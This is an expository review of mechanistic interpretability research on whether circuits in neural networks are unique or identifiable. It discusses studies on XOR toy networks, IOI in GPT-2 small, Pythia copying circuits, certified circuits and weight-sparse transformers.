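Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are also circuits for single prompts. Their nodes are features in a replacement model, which imitates the original network's MLPs with units easier to interpret. An edge gives one feature's contribution to another on that prompt. The method holds attention weights at the values they had on the prompt, so that these contributions are additive.

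Holding the weights fixed also holds the switches fixed. If a head acts as the switch above and the prompt sets S to 1, the graph contains an edge from A to Y but none from B or S. The graph correctly predicts the effect of a small change in A, but it doesn't show what happens on prompts where S is 0, or which prompts those are.

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace Gemma-2 2B on "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a prompt that the Anthropic researchers had also studied. An MLP in layer 17 adds a signal to the last token that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the last token. ACC++ does not trace what made the MLP write that signal.

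Graphs from many prompts are difficult to combine because averaging them mixes different mechanisms again, and keeping only the features they share may leave very little. Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits. This is indirect evidence about attribution graphs, which use a different kind of feature.

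### One circuit per task or one per context

The main argument for a single circuit is that it applies to new prompts. A collection of 3,000 circuits, one for each prompt, describes only those prompts until someone finds a rule for matching new prompts to circuits. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. Separate circuits can also exaggerate the differences between contexts. In Franco and colleagues' traces, for example, head 3.2 receives much the same signals with one name order as head 4.7 does with the other.

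The argument against a single circuit is that a good average score can hide complete failure on a rare kind of prompt. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how a model behaves in unusual situations. A researcher can avoid it without finding a circuit for every prompt, by scoring one circuit separately on each kind of prompt and splitting it only where a circuit from one kind fails on another by more than sampling noise can explain. By that standard, most of the variants that Rai and colleagues tested do not need two circuits, because at least one circuit in the pair usually works for both.

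Labelled graphs suggest a better format than an unlabelled union of circuits or a set of separate ones. The researcher would keep all the edges and label each with the condition under which it matters. For example, the label for a signal into head 9.9 might be "indirect object second". Researchers could then test whether the label holds beyond the original templates by running ablations on new sentences, which could prove it wrong.

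## Several circuits for one behaviour

The circuits in the previous section differed because the prompts differed. Circuits can also differ when the network, the task and the prompts stay the same. As Rai and colleagues point out, the usual workflow can return only one circuit, so a researcher who runs it once will not learn whether other circuits would do just as well.

### Every circuit in a small network

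The most direct way to count circuits is to test every subgraph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network trained as an XOR gate, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They ran each subgraph with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

A circuit shows only where a computation takes place, so they also looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs and outputs 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any output above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do. Both readings fit the neuron's activations, and such choices multiply from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

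Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. The researchers took two formulas for XOR and, for each, looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the formula's intermediate steps would. They found perfect matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks with none. No network had exactly one reading. These are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Preferring the smallest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

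Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar patterns in small Boolean networks, with more equivalent circuits in wider hidden layers and more redundant circuits for simpler tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

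Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can be attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen and colleagues instead searched for circuits that differ from those they had already found. They ran DiscoGP, the learned-mask method, to get a circuit $R$, and then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the edges of $R$:

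$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{removal}} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges and, when removed, leave the model unable to do it. In the last term, $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the new circuit keeps edge $e$, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the full graph. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the last three terms.

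On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the subject's name on every prompt. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. Together the circuits contain 2,351 distinct edges, of which they share only 96 (4.1%).

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The two circuits have a node overlap of 64%, but each includes about 70% of all nodes, and random sets that large would overlap by 54%.

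The same method found pairs of accurate circuits on eight other datasets, covering grammar and code completion. The edge overlap between the two circuits in a pair ranged from 5.1% to 11%.

### Twenty circuits and a chain of three edges

Chen and colleagues then produced a series of 20 IOI circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together these used 7,382 edges, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. The researchers conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

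The 11 shared edges are better evidence for a core than against one. Each circuit contains about 3% of the graph, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. When Chen and colleagues intersected circuits until only 11 edges remained, those edges alone were also enough to get over 90% of prompts right.

A chain of three of these edges reached 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

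Head 10.7 is the negative name mover that makes the right answer less likely in the intact model, so its success here is surprising. A likely explanation is that the chain supplies the head with values but gives its queries and keys no information about the prompt, so the head has to attend equally to every position. It lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and John's score falls more because John occurs twice and Mary only once. If this is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task in a way that the full model does not.

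The other circuits depend on this chain. Deleting its three edges from those circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues excluded the edges from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. The circuits have few edges in common but rely heavily on some of the edges they share.

Chen and colleagues argue that the chain is still dispensable, because DiscoGP found good circuits without it when they searched separately on each order of the names. Each order alone is a much easier problem, because if the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without detecting which name occurs twice.

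Cutting any one of the edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, since cutting one edge of a chain already stops whatever travels along it.

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's output depends on the sum of these amounts. Different sets of edges can then have nearly the same sum. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1 on some prompt, the sums lie between −10 and 10. Rounding them to the nearest 0.01 leaves only 2,001 possible values, so at least 93 of the choices must round to the same value. If the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, such small differences will not change the answer.

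The guarantee weakens with every added prompt. Two prompts allow about 4 million pairs of rounded values, far more than the number of circuits, so there may be no match. The proof in the paper counts one edge per head or MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The proof's bound on the number of possible outputs is at least $2^N$ for $N$ prompts, so the proof guarantees nothing for 156 or more prompts. The finer graph in the experiments has 32,491 edges, so the guarantee would cover more prompts there.

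The counting argument also shows only that two circuits match each other. The proof separately assumes that they match the full model. The argument makes it plausible that a large network has many equivalent circuits, but it does not explain the particular circuits that DiscoGP found.

### Different circuits that transfer

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

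To test whether edges found in only one condition were specialised for it, they first kept only the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges found only in one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points in the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, a transfer of 97%.

| Model | Edge overlap, same condition | Edge overlap, different conditions | Transfer | Circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all five |
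|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% | 14% |

Repeating the search in the same condition changed the circuit almost as much as switching conditions did. The edges common to all five conditions were often not enough to perform the task, but the edges found in at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters.

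Whole circuits did not always transfer so well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A test that did not use circuits supports their view that the computation is the same across bands. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt they had copied from at least 94% of the time.

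High transfer is informative only if the method can detect real differences, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

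Researchers can easily miss differences between circuits when they score a circuit by its components. This source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. If the circuit contains one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level scoring keeps all 100. For the edges common to all five conditions, it raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, compared with keeping only the selected edges.

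### Different circuits that fail on different prompts

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion about whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The study used the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

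The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, so two analysts could easily give contradictory accounts.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Nearly 2,500 circuits had 10 edges and more than 2,000 had 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18% of the total, and their overlap is only 0.1% even if the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger. Among circuits of equal size, the main group of layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

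Mahale also tested whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Raw agreement can mislead here, since two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts will agree on 82% even if their errors are unrelated ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, which is barely more than chance (kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale takes this as evidence against the view that discovery methods sample from a set of interchangeable circuits.

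Differences in circuit accuracy partly explain the conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They kept the method, ablation and metric fixed, and all their circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from about 51% accuracy at the smallest sizes to 95% at the largest. Circuits that perform near chance have no successful mechanism in common. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among Mahale's largest circuits, so low accuracy doesn't fully explain the conflict.

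The two studies also use different standards. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compare average accuracy. Their circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of individual examples. This is close to the agreement of about 79–92% that would be expected if circuits with their average accuracies, 88–96%, made unrelated errors. Both studies' results are therefore consistent with circuits that do equally well on average but fail on different prompts. Whether such circuits count as interchangeable depends on whether a researcher wants to explain average performance or individual answers.

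### Comparison with Markov equivalence

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe discovery algorithms as sampling from an equivalence class of circuits, which can be compared with a Markov equivalence class of graphs. Verma and Pearl's criterion determines exactly which graphs belong to a Markov equivalence class, whereas membership in a class of circuits depends on the prompts, metric, ablation and cut-off. For example, the three-edge circuit qualifies if the required accuracy is 85% but not if it is 90%.

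Having close enough scores is not an equivalence relation between circuits, because it is not transitive. Suppose three circuits score 80%, 84% and 88%, and scores within five points of each other count as equal. The first circuit then counts as equal to the second, and the second to the third, but the first does not count as equal to the third.

Causal discovery also assumes that exactly one member of the class produced the data, so the right intervention can rule out the others. In a transformer, however, every subgraph exists, and the full graph produced the behaviour. If two circuits keep different inputs of an OR gate, there may be no fact about which is true. Further experiments can reveal how the inputs combine, but a researcher can't use them to choose between the circuits without adding a requirement.

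All members of a Markov equivalence class share a skeleton, and a single CPDAG represents them. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits have only 11 edges in common. A researcher could record how often each edge appears across many runs, but these frequencies depend on the search. When the search had no overlap penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, rather than 11.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may meet the criterion equally well, or the network may contain several independent pathways. In causal discovery, the first corresponds to search errors, such as those of GES, and the second to Markov equivalence. The experiments on Pythia directly support these first two reasons. Showing that the network contains independent pathways would require ablating several of the circuits in the full model.

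### Objections and replies

Zero ablation puts a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and Chen and colleagues' IOI pairs depend on it. They also ran ACDC with activations from corrupted prompts, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 174 edges in common out of 608 in total, compared with 302 out of 6,951 under zero ablation. The 75 copying circuits did not use zero ablation either. Zero ablation therefore seems to exaggerate the variety of circuits but not to be the only cause of it.

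A loose criterion also exaggerates how much the circuits for one behaviour differ. When Edge Pruning used a loss based only on the task, the two least similar circuits it found for indirect object identification (IOI) overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

A more serious worry is that an optimised mask may build a mechanism instead of finding one. With 32,491 edges to choose from, DiscoGP could assemble a working route from parts that the model uses for something else. The three-edge circuit looks like an example. However, in a test by Bhaskar and colleagues, Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the known circuits of two transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from written programs. A learned mask can therefore find a real circuit, but a compiled transformer probably has far fewer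 parts that a mask could repurpose than a trained one does. ACDC learns no mask and still returns different circuits, so this problem cannot explain all the variation.

The exhaustive counts come from toy networks, and a language model might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. The later results on GPT-2 small and Pythia support their position, although these models are still small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

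Researchers could also accept several explanations and use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The equivalence between circuits is weaker, because they may match only on the prompts researchers have tested and only on average.

### Interpretive equivalence

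If many circuits can implement one algorithm, it may be better to compare whole sets of implementations than individual circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026) take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations, or high-level accounts of how a model does a task, equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

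To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. If $I(A)$ is the set of implementations of interpretation $A$, then $A_1$ and $A_2$ are ε-approximately equivalent when

$$d_H\big(I(A_1), I(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon.$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For {0, 1} and {0, 3}, it is 2, the distance from 3 to 1, which is the nearest number in the first set.

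Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva use a test called congruity. It starts with a circuit for each of two models and creates new versions of each model by changing components outside its circuit. In each of $n$ rounds, the test checks whether two versions of the first model have activations at least as similar to each other as to those of the second model. It then repeats the check with the models' roles reversed. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If $s$ of the $2n$ answers are yes, the score is

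$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When the models share an interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the score is close to 1. When every version is closer to its own kind, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Transformers built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

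On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different IOI circuits in the two families, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

The researcher still has to choose a circuit before applying the definition. The test changes the unimportant components, so the researcher must first identify them, and two IOI circuits with different components would produce different versions of the same model to test. The researcher must also fix how detailed an interpretation should be and limit how activations may correspond to its variables. Without such limits, almost any circuit could count as implementing almost any interpretation.

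## Assumptions that would make a circuit identifiable

Whether a circuit is identifiable depends on what counts as the right one. Sun and Toneva could compare interpretations only after choosing a circuit, and that choice depends on at least five other choices: the estimand, the set of nodes, the permitted interventions, the distribution of inputs and a rule for breaking ties.

### Candidate estimands

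One way to make a circuit unique is to include every edge for which changing the value it carries changes the output on at least one prompt, for at least one permitted setting of the other edges. Whether an edge qualifies doesn't depend on which other edges are kept, so the search order doesn't affect the result. But this circuit will be nearly the whole graph, because almost any change to a component's input changes a transformer's logits slightly.

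The usual alternative is the smallest subgraph that reproduces the behaviour within some tolerance. It is sparse, but there may be several. Suppose the output is

$$Y = \max(A, B) + C + 0.001D,$$

where all four inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The full output is 2.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, four possible estimands give these circuits:

| Estimand | Edges kept | Unique? | Output |
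|---|---|---|---|
| Every edge with a non-zero effect | A, B, C, D | Yes | 2.001 |
| Smallest sufficient subgraph | A and C, or B and C | No | 2 |
| Edges in every smallest sufficient subgraph | C | Yes | 1 |
| Edges in at least one of them | A, B, C | Yes | 2 |

The last row looks like a good compromise, but it can fail when effects cancel. If $Y = A + B - C$ and all three inputs are 1, the full output is 1. Either A or B alone reproduces it, but together they give 2.

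The first row also depends on the permitted interventions. If the researcher may cut only one edge at a time, neither A nor B has any effect, and only C and D remain.

A tie-breaking rule can always force a single answer. Alphabetical order would select A and C, but for reasons unrelated to the network. A more sensible rule is to select the circuit that best matches the full model. If B were 0.999 instead of 1, this rule would select A, but a slightly different set of prompts might reverse the ranking. Causal minimality also needed a tie-breaking rule, since both the true graph and the collider satisfied it.

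### The choice of nodes

All these estimands assume a fixed set of nodes. Sparsity doesn't determine which set to use, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

The choice can also change the apparent mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, the replacement models behind many attribution graphs, have units that can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model with a known Boolean mechanism and finds that they can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. A researcher could therefore find the only circuit in the replacement model and still be wrong about the original model's mechanism.

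### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen's puzzle shows why the permitted interventions matter. In it, a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable H copies X₁, and the output copies H, so X₂ has no effect on the output. However, the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose a researcher proposes the chain X₂ → H → output. The chain is wrong, because on the input (1, 0) it predicts 0 and the model outputs 1. But it predicts every value correctly on the two observed inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it also predicts the effect of interventions on H. For example, setting H to 1 on the input (0, 0) gives an output of 1, as the chain implies. Swapping in the other observed input doesn't expose the mistake either, because it changes X₁ and X₂ together.

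Regression has the same problem when two variables always have the same value. Here an experimenter can solve it by setting X₁ alone, but this means running the model on an input it never normally receives. Jørgensen argues that the false chain is not good enough even while the inputs stay equal, because interpretability should reveal how a model computes its output, so that researchers can predict what it will do on new inputs. A modest fix is to state the condition X₁ = X₂ in the explanation, as a labelled graph records the conditions under which an arrow has no effect.

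Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the inputs and interventions part of the estimand:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. In one test, Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier, choosing those whose activations varied least. The test then swapped in activations from other images and checked whether the reduced and original networks still agreed. When it swapped each remaining neuron with probability 0.1, they agreed 99% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, they agreed only 69% of the time.

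This estimand gives each circuit a unique score, but more than one circuit can meet the same threshold. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Asiaee could certify with 95% confidence that each circuit recovers at least 95%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves an estimation problem but does not solve identification.

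### Separating circuits by outputs and by interventions

*Which Circuit Is It?*, a series of LessWrong posts by unruly abstractions, tests how far experiments can narrow the choice of circuit. It follows up the exhaustive counts of Méloux and colleagues using an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each.

Several sets of neurons gave perfect accuracy on the four possible inputs. Counting edges did not single out one circuit, because some had the same number. The two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44, were still hard to tell apart on noisy inputs and on values far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10). In another network, trained with almost no noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on unusual ones.

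The next experiments changed activations inside the first network. When the changes stayed within a neuron's normal range, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly better than circuit 44. Most circuits passed the test of extreme changes to neurons in the circuit, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at extreme values, so that test was uninformative. Extreme changes to neurons outside the circuit altered the full network's behaviour for every circuit tested, so no circuit contained all the neurons that could affect that behaviour.

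The fourth post, *comparing across possible worlds*, treats each circuit as a single component and patches it between clean and corrupted runs. Several circuits were perfectly sufficient and necessary by this test. Patching the rest of the network was more informative. If a circuit is the whole cause of the behaviour, patching in clean activations from outside it should not restore the answer in a corrupted run, and patching in corrupted activations from outside it should not destroy the answer in a clean run. Circuit 34 scored highest on both counts.

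But this result determined only which neurons were in the circuit. Circuits with the same neurons but different connections all got the same scores, perhaps because the tests patched neurons rather than single connections. The experiment also covers only one tiny network, and no independent evidence shows that circuit 34 is the one the network uses.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make the result of a search stable. They run a discovery algorithm on many random subsamples of a dataset, leaving out each example with probability $p$. A component enters the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it. The method rules it out if more than $\tau$ exclude it, and otherwise abstains, which also keeps it out of the circuit. The guarantee covers any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

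$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

A subsample leaves out all $r$ edited examples with probability $p^r$, in which case the edits have no effect. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most $1 - p^r$, so a share that started above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p^r \geq 1.5 - \tau$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this guarantee covers one edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends it to 59 edits, but each run then uses only about 1% of the data.

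The argument guarantees only that most runs will still agree, although Anani and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the circuit does not change. Suppose the algorithm always includes a component unless one particular new example is present. With $p = 0.6$, adding that example lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%, so a new search with the same 95% cut-off would abstain.

On GPT-2 small, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy on IOI with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. On Greater-Than, certified circuits needed 1% and EAP-IG alone needed 4%.

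The image results are harder to interpret because each circuit belongs to one class and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%.

A stable circuit isn't necessarily unique either. ACDC's search order determines which of an OR gate's two edges it keeps. If the order stays fixed, ACDC keeps the same edge on every subsample, and the certification method certifies that edge. If the runs split evenly between the two edges, the method would abstain on both, and the circuit would lose the gate.

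### Networks with a planted circuit

Researchers can also build a mechanism into a network and check whether discovery methods find it. Tracr, for example, compiles a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train more realistic transformers to follow such programs. During training, they swap components' activations between inputs. A swap inside the planted circuit must have the same effect as the corresponding swap in the program, and a swap outside it must leave the output correct. When they dropped the second requirement, components outside the circuit still affected the output.

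On 16 of these networks, ACDC recovered the planted edges better than EAP did, and about as well as EAP-IG. EAP had done better than ACDC when compared against human-made circuits, but the planted networks have unusually small gradients, which may put EAP at a disadvantage. The networks are also very small, and each runs only one algorithm.

Even when a circuit is planted in a network, which components appear to belong to it depends on the intervention. Components outside the planted circuit have little effect under resampling or mean ablation, but some matter under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, or may only confirm that zero ablation is unreliable. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that counts x's and concluded that prompts alone do not define a best circuit, even when the program is known.

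The training also swaps outside components one at a time. Suppose three of them always carry the same value and affect the output by majority vote. Swapping any one of them would not change the majority, so the training would miss all three.

### Networks with few weights

A network with fewer connections should allow fewer rival circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes OpenAI models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each edge is a single non-zero weight, so even the estimand that keeps every active edge has far fewer candidates. At the same task accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a comparable dense model.

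One of these circuits closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. It uses two neurons and two channels of an attention head, which have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and it needs nine of those edges. Another circuit, which counts nested brackets, is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217.

Even with sparse weights, several circuits can sometimes fit equally well. The OpenAI researchers sometimes merged redundant components by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, but notes that one weight can be part of many circuits.

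Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows that a circuit search can mislead when two signals are always equal in its prompts, like the inputs in Jørgensen's puzzle. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and looked for circuits that complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. The two names in the search prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second.

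Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the circuits from those runs almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such prompts. Including same-gender prompts in the search would have distinguished these circuits from the others that met the target.

The search could also find a circuit for a task that the model had no reason to learn. When the task was to predict "is" for male names and "when" for female names, about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. These failures are evidence against the pruning method rather than against sparse training itself.

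### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification", meaning that a circuit can score well without being the mechanism. They ask researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract and name the basis for it. They want the main text to list the assumptions and say how each could be tested or what would count against it, and what would change if it were false. A patching study, for example, might assume that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric captures the behaviour.

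Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten papers. They selected the papers deliberately, and one person rated them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so partly.

Two people then rated 30 papers. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the raters' disagreements. The raters often disagreed about whether papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26), and they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu consider it a robust finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section, but an abstract could not show whether the paper had one.

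They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing the possibility of parallel pathways. This is unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and reported that their circuit did badly on a completeness test.

The proposal is still reasonable without the audit. In a statement for the IOI circuit, researchers might specify attention heads as the nodes, mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names, 15 sentence templates as the inputs, and a tolerance for the logit difference. They would also report whether other circuits meet that tolerance. This would not make the circuit unique, but readers could see which choices the circuit depends on. Lin and Liu recognise that such statements could become a formality and want reviewers to look for substance.

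### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Many people who use a circuit want to predict or change what a model does, and may not care whether another circuit would work equally well. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a bracket-counting circuit that measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both attacks worked on the full model, and the long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

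They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they edited the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and used these maps to apply the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. None of these results required proof that only one circuit could explain the behaviour.

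If two circuits make the same predictions for every input and intervention that anyone will use, choosing between them has no practical consequences. Insisting on one circuit can even make the description less accurate. For example, either input to an OR gate is enough to activate it, but a rule that keeps only one input leaves out the fact that the other would also be enough.

The argument against requiring uniqueness everywhere is convincing, but it depends on the rival circuits giving the same answers in the cases that matter. Drori's circuits gave the same answers on the kind of prompts used to find them, but opposite answers on others. Control can also require finding more than one sufficient circuit, because preventing a behaviour means blocking every route that can produce it.

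In causal inference, an effect can be identifiable even if the graph is not. Suppose the graph contains A → C ← B, and a variable W is adjacent only to A. Observational data cannot distinguish W → A from A → W, but both graphs imply the same effect of A on C, so a researcher who cares only about that effect does not need to choose between them.

The same standard would work for circuits. A researcher could collect many circuits that pass the test and compare their predictions on the inputs of interest. Drori's 77 circuits would have disagreed on same-gender prompts, so even a researcher who did not know the right answers would have had reason to doubt them. Agreement would be less conclusive, because circuits from the same search can make the same mistake.
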